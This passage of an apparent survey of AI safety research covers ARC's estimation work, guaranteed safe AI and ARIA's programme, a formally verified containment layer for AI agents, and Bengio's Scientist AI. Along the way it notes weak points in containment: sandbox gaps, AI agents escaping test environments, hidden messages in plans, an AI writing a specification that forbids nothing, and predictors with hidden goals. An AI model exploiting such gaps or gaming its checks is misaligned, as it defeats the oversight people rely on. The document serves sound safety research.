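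So far ARC has worked mostly on simple networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Its methods beat sampling when a network's layers are wide, but break down as the number of layers grows. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited outsiders to do better, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants write a program that estimates the average output of random networks with eight hidden layers, and the most accurate program within a computing limit wins one of the prizes. That contest needs no breaker, because the organisers can measure the error, but they warn that a program could cheat by tampering with the tool that counts its computations.

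Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and calls ARC's approach the most promising backup plan. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

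## Guaranteed safe AI and the British programme that funded it

ARC wants an AI to report honestly what it knows, so that people can tell which of its plans to approve. Other researchers want to use an AI's plans without trusting it at all. The AI would have to supply a mathematical proof that its plan meets a written safety rule, and a simple program would check the proof before anyone carried out the plan. Researchers call this family of ideas guaranteed safe AI. Its supporters have narrowed their claims since 2023, and the British funding agency that backed it with £59 million has changed its plans.

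### "The only path to controllable AGI"

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest version of the claim, calling such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). An AI would write software together with a proof that the software meets a specification approved by people. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would run only software with a valid proof. In one of the paper's examples, terrorists try to use an AGI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and a drone to spread it. The plot would fail because every machine involved would require a proof of safety.

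The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for the proof language Metamath can be written in about 300 lines of code. People don't need to understand the AI, or even the proof, as long as the specification and the checker are right. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped AI would extract what a large neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They didn't expect to verify such networks directly.

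Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast that AI would soon be good at finding proofs has held up well, as the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows. Their argument that there is no other path is weaker. It relies on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that a safety property without a proof must be possible to violate, and that a powerful AI may well find out how.

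This is correct for a computer that the axioms describe completely. In principle someone could check every state, and the record of those checks would be a proof. But 300 bits of memory already have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, so a proof can exist that nobody will find, and a system without a known proof may still be safe. If the property concerns people or viruses, the axioms will also describe the world incompletely. The lack of a proof then shows only that the axioms don't rule out harm. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without a proof, but rightly point out that people would have no guarantee of it. This makes proof the only path to a guarantee, which is a smaller claim than the one in the subtitle.

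### World model, specification and verifier

A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in a more cautious paper. They included Bengio, whose own design belongs to the same family. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions would lead to. A safety specification defines which results are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. Each component has a scale of strength:

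| Component | A weak level | A middle level | The strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: human judges go by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
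| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier of at least level 8, which can calculate after a limited time how much it has left unchecked. One system can mix levels, for example by using a very strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. They also want developers to keep using tests and other methods as part of a "portfolio". They argue in the abstract that their approach is necessary, but in the conclusion they write only that it "may be necessary".

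### A tank that must not overheat

A small example shows what such a proof covers. Suppose an AI controls the heater in a tank of liquid, and the specification is that the liquid never gets hotter than 50°C. The world model consists of three statements:

- With the heater on, the liquid warms by at most 2°C a minute.
- With the heater off, it doesn't warm.
- The thermometer is never wrong by more than 1°C.

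A small program called a gatekeeper reads the thermometer once a minute. It lets the AI turn the heater on for the next minute only if the reading is 47°C or lower. In that case the liquid's true temperature is at most 48°C, so a minute later it is at most 50°C. If the reading is higher, the heater stays off and the liquid doesn't warm. A tank that starts the minute within the limit therefore ends it within the limit, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's goals or abilities.

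This proves that the liquid stays at or below 50°C if the three statements are true. Whether the actual tank overheats also depends on how well the model matches it. If someone fits a stronger heater that warms the liquid by 3°C a minute, the temperature can go from 48°C to 51°C even though the proof is still correct. The same could happen if a switch sticks or a chemical reaction warms the liquid while the heater is off. The specification would also be wrong if the liquid were dangerous at 45°C.

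Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that allows for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute, the guarantee is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. A guarantee of 99% for a year requires an ε of about one in 52 million per minute.

The proof can't supply that figure. By the rule of three, establishing it from observation alone would take about 300 years of records from one tank, all consistent with the model. Engineers would do better to leave a wider margin and argue from physics, since a heater of known power can add only a limited amount of heat.

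They can also add a monitor, which compares what happens with what the model allows and switches control to a simpler backup system if there is a mismatch. For the tank, the backup could just cut the power, but a self-driving car needs one that can bring it safely to a stop. The monitor has to react before harm occurs, so the safety margin must be wide enough that the first mismatch does no harm.

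### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that its supporters "haven't actually solved the problem", only moved it, because they still have to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather supporters spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

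Andrew Dickson made a similar objection, citing the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed, but nobody proved that it would land, and a short circuit could still have ended the mission. Dickson expected guarantees about the physical world to cover short periods at best.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They replied that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, but theirs at least makes those beliefs explicit. These are good replies, though an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argued that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, people can build a good enough world model. This is less convincing, because an AI could do great harm with a model that is right about one plan, while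 a guarantee needs a model that covers every way the AI could cause harm.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, wrote the fullest defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the tank's model, "at most 2°C a minute", is true whether the liquid warms by 0.3°C or 1.9°C a minute. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and for some things that can't.

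Ammann applies the idea to viruses. Nobody can predict exactly how ill a new virus would make someone, but showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to rule out infection. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. How well the preceding point answers this objection depends on the subject. For a heater, the power rating settles most of the question. For a virus, someone would have to show that the model of proteins and cells leaves out no route to infection. Even then, a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin could pass the test because it wouldn't infect anybody. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that monitors would be pointless if anyone had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because a conditional guarantee is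 more useful if monitors check its conditions.

Ammann replies that a guarantee covering a short period can be enough. The gatekeeper may only need to prove that the backup system could still bring everything back to safety after the AI's next step or two, and can then repeat the check before each new step.

A clever AI could also hide a harmful message in a plan that passes every check. Ammann proposes making the AI prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit, the same limit as in Yampolskiy's box with yes-or-no answers. Few practical problems have only one correct answer, though, and one commenter asked what share of valuable work this would cover. Ammann would accept a looser limit on the AI's choices where necessary.

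### What the defenders conceded

The main concessions were about scope. Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI doesn't guarantee complete safety, isn't meant to give an AI good goals, and isn't a promising way to make chatbots safe, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is harmful. It works best in fields that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. Ammann also doesn't expect it to contain an AI that can discover and exploit new physics. The remaining claim, that the approach deserves serious investment, is much weaker than the claim that it is "the only path".

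Omohundro conceded less in a comment on the same post, insisting that any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal methods. Omohundro agreed with one of Hatfield-Dodds's main objections, that proofs about the inner workings of large language models are unlikely to be practical, but answered that the gatekeeper doesn't need such proofs because it checks only what the AI proposes to do.

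Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI would make only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds estimated that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro then defended a narrower claim, replying that they had meant a list of permitted DNA sequences, perhaps chosen by a biosafety board, and a machine that provably makes nothing else. Such a machine is much more plausible and would be worth having. But the board would have to determine which sequences are safe without a proof, so in this case Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved.

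Hatfield-Dodds also complained that supporters point to well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow uses, such as securing power grids and water supplies, would together provide real protection against dangerous AI. Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this criticism was unfair because the framework was less than a year old, and said that projects already under way, including some with British funding, would serve as tests.

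### The programme's original thesis

The British money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple designed a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes its goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, explained the reasoning in a thesis that ARIA published for comment. Each part of the programme would try to disprove a claim that sceptics make:

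| Part | The sceptics' claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts without mathematical training write models and specifications of, say, a power grid |
| Machine learning | Training an AI to meet such a specification isn't economically competitive | A controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
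| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | An organisation that relies on one in its real operations |

Dalrymple also explained that success could make the world safer by persuading countries and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. They might agree if the restriction had to last less than 15 years and they would still get more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple suggested that they expected 30 years and 3% at the time, and would expect 13 years and 6% after a successful programme. These figures are only illustrative because they come from a simplified game-theory model, but they show the expectations the programme was trying to change.

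ARIA was already revising the plan in response to feedback. It brought forward the work with industries that might use the results, so that their needs would shape the research. The later version also broadened the machine-learning part to include level 7 verifiers, one level below what Dalrymple and colleagues consider necessary for a strong guarantee. The subtitle changed from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design".

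### The change of course

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning part. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasons. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Dalrymple thought AI companies would probably soon develop many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund, so ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. When Dalrymple mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tooling.

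ARIA next dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity its priority, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Projects already under way continued. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. In that plan, it assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but it concluded that rapid progress had proved this false. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann took over as director.

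In May 2026, Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. It repeats that AI has progressed faster than expected and adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software and other systems far faster than people can. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

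ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning phase before choosing anyone to do the work, so the sceptics' claim about competitiveness remains untested. ARIA's reasons for cancelling did not include a world model that turned out to be too inaccurate or a proof that was impossible to find. Faster AI progress even helps one component, the verifier, because AI can find more of the proofs.

However, the new plan postpones the hardest test, which is whether the approach works for physical systems. A program's code describes almost completely what the program will do, whereas a model of a power grid has to account for weather, ageing equipment and millions of customers. Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that formal verification works for software, so success with software would not answer their objection about world models. Ammann hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools improve.

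Software is a good place to start. About a decade ago, a US defence research programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter, but the proofs took enormous effort. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA's 2026 funding call invites some teams to build verified components and others to attack them, which is sensible because people have found bugs in verified software before.

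### Learning from a published plan

If ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning phase without explanation, many people would probably have concluded that guaranteed safe AI had failed. Because ARIA published its original thesis and kept it online, outsiders can see which assumptions changed and check how well ARIA describes the changes. In November 2025 it said that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". That was reasonable while only the machine-learning work had gone. By May 2026 the programme had also changed how it planned to reduce the risk from AI, relying on resilience instead of international agreement.

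The published record is less helpful for judging whether ARIA made the right decision. The original thesis did not state how much AI progress would make the machine-learning work unnecessary, and ARIA has not published an estimate of how likely international agreement was before or after it changed its mind. By Dalrymple's account, stopping hadn't seemed possible until a colleague suggested it. A funder could improve on this by writing down at the start the conditions for ending each part of a programme. For example, it could decide to stop paying for specialised AI once general models can produce a certain kind of proof. Such a rule would speed up good decisions and make it harder to blame a real failure on changed circumstances.

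ARIA exists to fund research that might not happen otherwise, so its funding of guaranteed safe AI is not evidence that the approach works. Ammann argued only that it was worth trying. Anyone deciding whether to rely on it should look at the demonstrations and how well they withstand attack.

They should also look at who wrote the specifications. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will increasingly have to place their trust in the specifications and assumptions. AI will help write those too, so the new thesis lists as an open question how far the programme depends on AI being well aligned, and whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

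## A software layer proved to contain any AI agent

Even critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that formal verification works for software. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses it to contain AI agents. The paper leaves the AI unverified and proves that the ordinary software around it will carry out only permitted actions.

An AI agent has two main parts. The model produces text, such as a request to send an email. Another program, the agentic framework, reads the request and sends the email. The model can't send anything by itself, so the framework can block the email. Moon and Varshney compare this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity if operators lose control, whatever the rest of the reactor is doing.

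In its announcement of Moon's talk, *Containment Verification*, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars promises a proof that applies even if the AI is "superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial". The theorem does have this property, but the protection it gives depends on whether the AI can affect the world without going through the framework.

### A proof that covers every AI

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language in which people write a specification alongside the code and a tool called the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. Moon and Varshney represent the AI as a procedure with no code inside, specified only to return one of the actions the framework offers. The verifier therefore has to prove that the framework behaves properly whichever action comes back. Computer scientists call this a havoc model. Because the proof doesn't depend on predicting what the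 AI will do, the halting-problem argument doesn't rule it out.

The theorem relates a short model of the framework, M, to a detailed description of its implementation, I. At each step the framework is in some state s, and the AI chooses an action a. The framework then produces an effect e, which may be "nothing happens", and moves to a new state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if the step is allowed. The theorem has two premises:

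- **A1.** For every sequence of actions an AI could choose, every step of the model satisfies the model's policy, Π_M(s, a, e, s′).
- **A2.** The implementation refines the model. The two start in matching states. Whenever their states match and the implementation takes a step on action a, the model can take a step on the same action, with a matching effect, that leaves them in matching states again. If the model's step satisfies Π_M, the implementation's step satisfies its own policy, Π_I.

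It follows that every step of the implementation satisfies Π_I, whatever AI is choosing the actions. For any run of the implementation under any AI, A2 gives a run of the model that matches it step by step, with the same actions. By A1, each of the model's steps is allowed, so by A2 each of the implementation's steps is allowed too.

So far the result covers only the effects in the description of the implementation. To extend it to the real world, Moon and Varshney add an assumption called effect exclusivity. Under this assumption, the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework's checked list of actions, and each such effect appears in the description. If that is true, every effect the agent has on the world complies with the policy.

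### An email agent with three actions

Suppose a company's email agent can take three actions. Search(w) looks up the words w in the customer database and shows the AI the results. Send(r, t) is a request for the framework to send text t to address r. Finish ends the session. The company's one rule is that messages may go only to addresses on an approved list, L, which contains Alice's and Bob's.

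| The AI's action | What the framework does | Why the step is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Search(w) | Returns the results to the AI | It sends no message |
| Send(r, t), with r on the list | Sends t to r | The recipient is on the list |
| Send(r, t), with r not on the list | Refuses | It sends no message |
| Finish | Stops | It sends no message |

These four cases cover everything the AI can do. There are infinitely many possible texts, but the framework's decisions don't depend on t, so the proof doesn't have to check each text.

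The proof also has to show that L stays the same, because an AI that could add addresses could write to anyone. L is the approved list at the start, and no action changes it, so it is still the approved list after every step. This establishes A1 for the example. To establish A2, someone would have to show that the real code, with its retries, error messages and stored addresses, never sends a message that the simple version would refuse.

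The company now knows that no AI can email a stranger through the framework, even one that has read the proof. But the AI could still send Alice a customer's private records, lie to Bob about a payment, or persuade Alice to forward a message to someone who isn't on the list. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee, because a policy about actions doesn't cover what a message means. The rule also doesn't ensure that the agent is useful, since a framework that refused every request would satisfy it.

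Effect exclusivity can fail in easily overlooked ways. Suppose the company's mail server also sends copies to any address in a message's copy line, but the description of the framework doesn't include one. A stranger could then receive a message even though every step in the proof is correct. A second, forgotten internet connection on the agent's computer could allow the same thing.

### How the PocketFlow proof was made

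Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that passes control from one task to the next according to the AI's choices. Their version offers four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. They believe this is the first agentic framework verified by proof.

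Verifying software this way has usually taken too much work to be practical. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Moon and Varshney had AI write the proof, the model of PocketFlow and much of the specification. Dafny then checked the proof for each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Because of this check, nobody has to trust the AI's proof, but the AI could still write a specification that forbids nothing.

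Moon and Varshney took two precautions against this. They had the AI derive the safety property from a fixed template and a description of the framework's interface, without seeing the code, so that it couldn't simply restate what the code does. They also put each result through three tests before the final check:

1. The Dafny files have to be well formed.
2. If the proof's contents are stripped out, the verifier has to reject it.
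3. If an AI inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, the verifier has to reject that too.

The researchers tried the system on two agents, with and without the restriction on seeing the code. Every result passed, but one was nearly worthless. It involved an agent that retrieved documents and was supposed to open only approved ones. The template had places to record files and tool calls, but not documents. When the AI could see the code, it identified this mismatch and wrote a specification in which the list of tool calls always stayed empty. The rule that every tool call on the list must be approved was therefore always satisfied, and no rule covered the documents. When the AI couldn't see the code, it treated opening a document as a kind of tool call, so the rule did apply.

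Moon and Varshney report this failure themselves and suggest also testing whether every safety rule applies to something the agent can do. Their example is strong evidence that people need to read a specification even after a machine has checked the proof.

### Who could check the trusted base

Moon and Varshney list the parts of their trusted base, which makes it possible to ask who could check each one.

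| Part of the trusted base | What could be wrong | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | It permits something harmful | The people at risk, with help from a security specialist |
| The links between the model and the implementation | They match the wrong states or effects | A Dafny specialist with the full source |
| Effect exclusivity | The agent has another way to act | Security engineers with access to the running system |
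| The code that turns the AI's text into actions | It does something besides producing an action | A programmer with the source |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | They accept a false proof or translate correct code wrongly | Specialists, using Dafny's public code |

The policy is the easiest part to check. The theorem as printed requires the path of every file the agent reads to start with the name of the workspace folder. On an ordinary file system, such a path can still lead outside the folder, because the folder can contain a shortcut to another place. Other code would have to handle shortcuts first, and the paper doesn't describe any such code. The rule about tools requires only that each tool be on the approved list, so if email is approved, the rule doesn't limit who receives the messages. The method allows stricter rules, such as the one about Alice and Bob, but the PocketFlow policy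 doesn't include them.

The links are less worrying than their place on the list suggests. The theorem uses them only to get from the model to the implementation. If the policy for the implementation is right and the verifier accepts the proof, a badly chosen link can't make the conclusion false. The policy also holds if the code that reads the AI's text mistakes one action for another, because the proof covers every action. The danger is a flaw that lets the text do something other than select an action.

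Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) note in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that nobody has proved Dafny's own compiler or verifier correct. Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) found 31 bugs in the two tools in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, and *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* reports 24 more in the compiler. Nine of those could make a verified program run but behave differently from its source code. Nezamabadi and colleagues built verified replacements for both tools, but only for a part of Dafny that lacks some data types the PocketFlow proof uses. Other proof languages have similar problems. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a bug that made Lean mark a bogus proof as correct.

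Moon and Varshney tested the compiled PocketFlow program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted effects. This is a sensible check on the compiler, though it wouldn't reveal an effect that the program produced but failed to record.

Effect exclusivity is the hardest to check, and the AI's ability matters here because a more capable AI is more likely to find an existing gap in the software. Moon and Varshney argue that a match between the specification and the running software "does not weaken with model capability", which is true in that a more capable AI doesn't create new gaps. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Sandboxes also have gaps. AI agents escaped test environments in 2026, and Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a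 decade.

Even so, their approach has an advantage over relying on an AI's good behaviour. Engineers who find a gap in a framework can close it for every AI that uses the framework, but they have to assess the aims of each new AI separately.

### Where verified software has failed

Researchers have looked for bugs in other software that came with proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months studying IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that coordinate data across several computers. The PocketFlow proof follows the same pattern as IronFleet's, and both are written in Dafny. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote a program that generates random C code and used it to test 11 compilers, including CompCert, most of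 which has a machine-checked proof. They reported more than 325 bugs in all, but few in CompCert.

| Software | Bugs in the parts the proof was meant to protect | Bugs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | None in the protocols that coordinate the computers | 11 in or around the code that connects the system to networks and disks, 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools |
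| CompCert | None in the verified stages that optimise code, after about six years of processor time | 6 in the unverified first stage, 2 from a gap in the model of a processor, and a handful of crashes |

The proofs seem to have worked very well. Yang and colleagues had found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because those systems are much larger and have many more users. But they also give a good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code, which can break its specification only if the programmers make a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

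The 16 bugs in the three distributed systems were still serious. Nine of the 11 in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. In Verdi, that code used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them inside a user's data, so one request could run as several. A containment layer could have the same weakness if a later program treated part of a permitted message as a command. A Verdi server also crashed while running code generated from a verified program, because the proof didn't cover how much memory the program would need.

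The problems in specifications and tools are even more like what happened with PocketFlow. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the feature that stops it from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this. In Chapar, a check on a sample application tested the wrong variable, so it could never fail. IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood, if the underlying prover crashed.

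In a more recent example, AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a common compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. The AI found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the software that runs all Lean programs. It also found a way to crash the program through a part that nobody had verified.

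All this suggests that reviewers of a containment layer should spend most of their time on the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools around the proved code. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faulty parts usually came to only a few hundred lines, and their own testing tools, aimed at those parts, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Lost messages and sudden crashes triggered many of the bugs in the distributed systems, so some might have stayed hidden for years. A containment layer needs this kind of testing more than a database does, because an AI that wanted to get out could look for such bugs deliberately.

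### What a reviewer can confirm

A reader with only the paper can confirm that the theorem follows from its premises, since the argument takes a few lines, and can judge whether the policy forbids enough. They can't confirm that PocketFlow satisfies the premises, because the paper prints only extracts from the proof and says that the full source is kept separately. Acceptance at a workshop doesn't settle this either. The call for papers from Agents in the Wild (2026), the workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, allowed two weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions. The organisers don't publish reviews, and nothing public shows whether a reviewer ran the proof.

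With the full source, a Dafny specialist could rerun the verifier and look for any statement it accepts without proof. They could make small harmful changes to the program and see whether the proof fails, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. *MutDafny* (2025) offers a tool for this kind of test. They could also compile the program and watch what it does to files and network connections, rather than rely on its own record. These checks would have to cover the Dafny version of PocketFlow and the Python code that Dafny generates from it, because the guarantee doesn't apply to the original Python program that anyone can download.

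Engineers have to examine the system in use to tell whether effect exclusivity holds in a particular company, because source code alone can't show this. They need to check everything that could compromise it, including the passwords the system can reach, the other programs on the computer and any route by which the agent could act without the framework. They have to check again whenever someone adds a tool or changes the settings. Changes to the framework itself may also require a new proof. Donaldson reports that adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of re-verification, though AI may now greatly reduce that work.

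Engineers also have to look at what the permitted actions can do. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their guarantee does very little for a framework whose actions include a general-purpose command line. Because many current agents need to write and run code, a company may have to choose between a narrow list of actions that it can check and an agent that can do the work it wants. PocketFlow's four types of action don't show how well the method handles that choice. Moon and Varshney plan to try the method next on larger frameworks such as LangChain, and they regard interfaces with dozens of action types as the real engineering test.

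## Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

Moon and Varshney designed their containment layer to work whatever goals the AI inside it has, whereas Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI without goals. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. People would give it a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and it would return the probability that the statement is true. The older oracle proposals would have confined an AI that might already have goals, but Bengio hopes to train one that never develops any.

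### One claim in three versions

Fortune published the boldest version of the claim in January 2026, in an interview titled *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). The headline refers to a fix for "AI's biggest risks", but Bengio's own claim was narrower. He was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do it "in a reasonable number of years". He also told Goldman that a technical solution wouldn't be enough, because people could misuse even a safe method. In April, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he hadn't "put out the math yet", so outsiders couldn't yet check the argument.

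The second version appeared on 2 July in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It announces a "formal safety case" and describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". It also cautions that the argument rests on assumptions and covers only the risk that a predictor develops hidden goals. But one of LawZero's directors calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems, and the press repeated this idea. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented the safety case as support for an AI that would "watch, judge, and block" models already in use.

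Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call their arguments in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* "semi-formal". They prove that the chance of a dangerous predictor is no greater than the product of two quantities, then argue informally that the product is small. LawZero's plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*, omits this distinction between proof and informal argument and concludes that the training "does not produce a schemer".

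### Recording who said what

Today's language models learn by predicting the next word of text written by people, who often write to persuade, flatter or deceive. The models may learn those habits along with the facts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore first use software to convert the training data into two kinds of records. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which records who said something, where and when. For example, *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, notes that it is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth but true that Ptolemy wrote that it does.

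The software that would do this labelling doesn't exist yet. The paper lists requirements for it but gives no algorithm. Mistakes could be serious, because the predictor treats a factual record as certain, so no later evidence can outweigh it. Bengio and colleagues would label doubtful cases as communication acts and check the data for suspicious records. But it is unclear which statements would count as factual. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas the paper would record scientific theories as claims people have made.

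### Training towards the posterior

Once claims are recorded as claims, they become evidence. Suppose that 10% of new drugs work, and that companies announce success for 90% of the drugs that work and 50% of those that don't. If a company announces success, Bayes' rule puts the chance that its drug works at

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%.

A model that imitated the company would assert that the drug works. Statisticians call the 10% the prior and the 17% the posterior. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor, Q, that comes close to the posterior for any statement, given all the data. They write this posterior as Pₙ, where n is the number of records. During training, a score called the loss measures how far Q is from Pₙ, and it reaches zero only if the two agree on every question. Computing Pₙ exactly would require weighing every possible theory of the world, which nobody can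 do, so Q can only approach it.

The authors call such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior and the data rather than on what people want to hear, but those answers can still be wrong.

Whenever the data record that someone claimed X, training also has to account for whether X is true. The Explainer suggests hidden facts of this kind, and Q estimates how likely they are. Bengio and his coauthors expect true facts to explain the records better than habits of speech do, since one fact about a drug can account for what many unconnected people write about it. They also offer this as an answer to ARC's worry about a reporter that tells people what they would believe anyway, but accept that it is only partial because Q could contain information that it never expresses in words.

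### No reward for consequences

If training rewarded a predictor whenever its forecasts came true, the predictor could learn to make them come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require "consequence invariance", meaning that training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. Q learns from a fixed set of records. It can learn to predict what would happen if it gave a certain answer, but the actual results of its answers never feed back into the same training run. Developers can't choose between two versions of Q by seeing which does better in use, though they can add what they observe after release to a later predictor's training data.

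The formal definition of consequence-invariant training relies on symmetry under shuffles of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For a predictor Q and a shuffle σ, σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled one. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle, Q and σQ always have the same loss and every update treats them alike.

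Suppose, for example, that a number goes up or down by one at each step, and that forecasting "up" makes "up" more likely. Swapping up and down is a shuffle of this kind. A fully invariant predictor that pulled the number towards +10 would have to pull equally towards −10, so it couldn't steer the number to +10 from wherever it happened to be. It could still hold the number near zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The paper points out this exception and says that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world offers, which it doesn't analyse.

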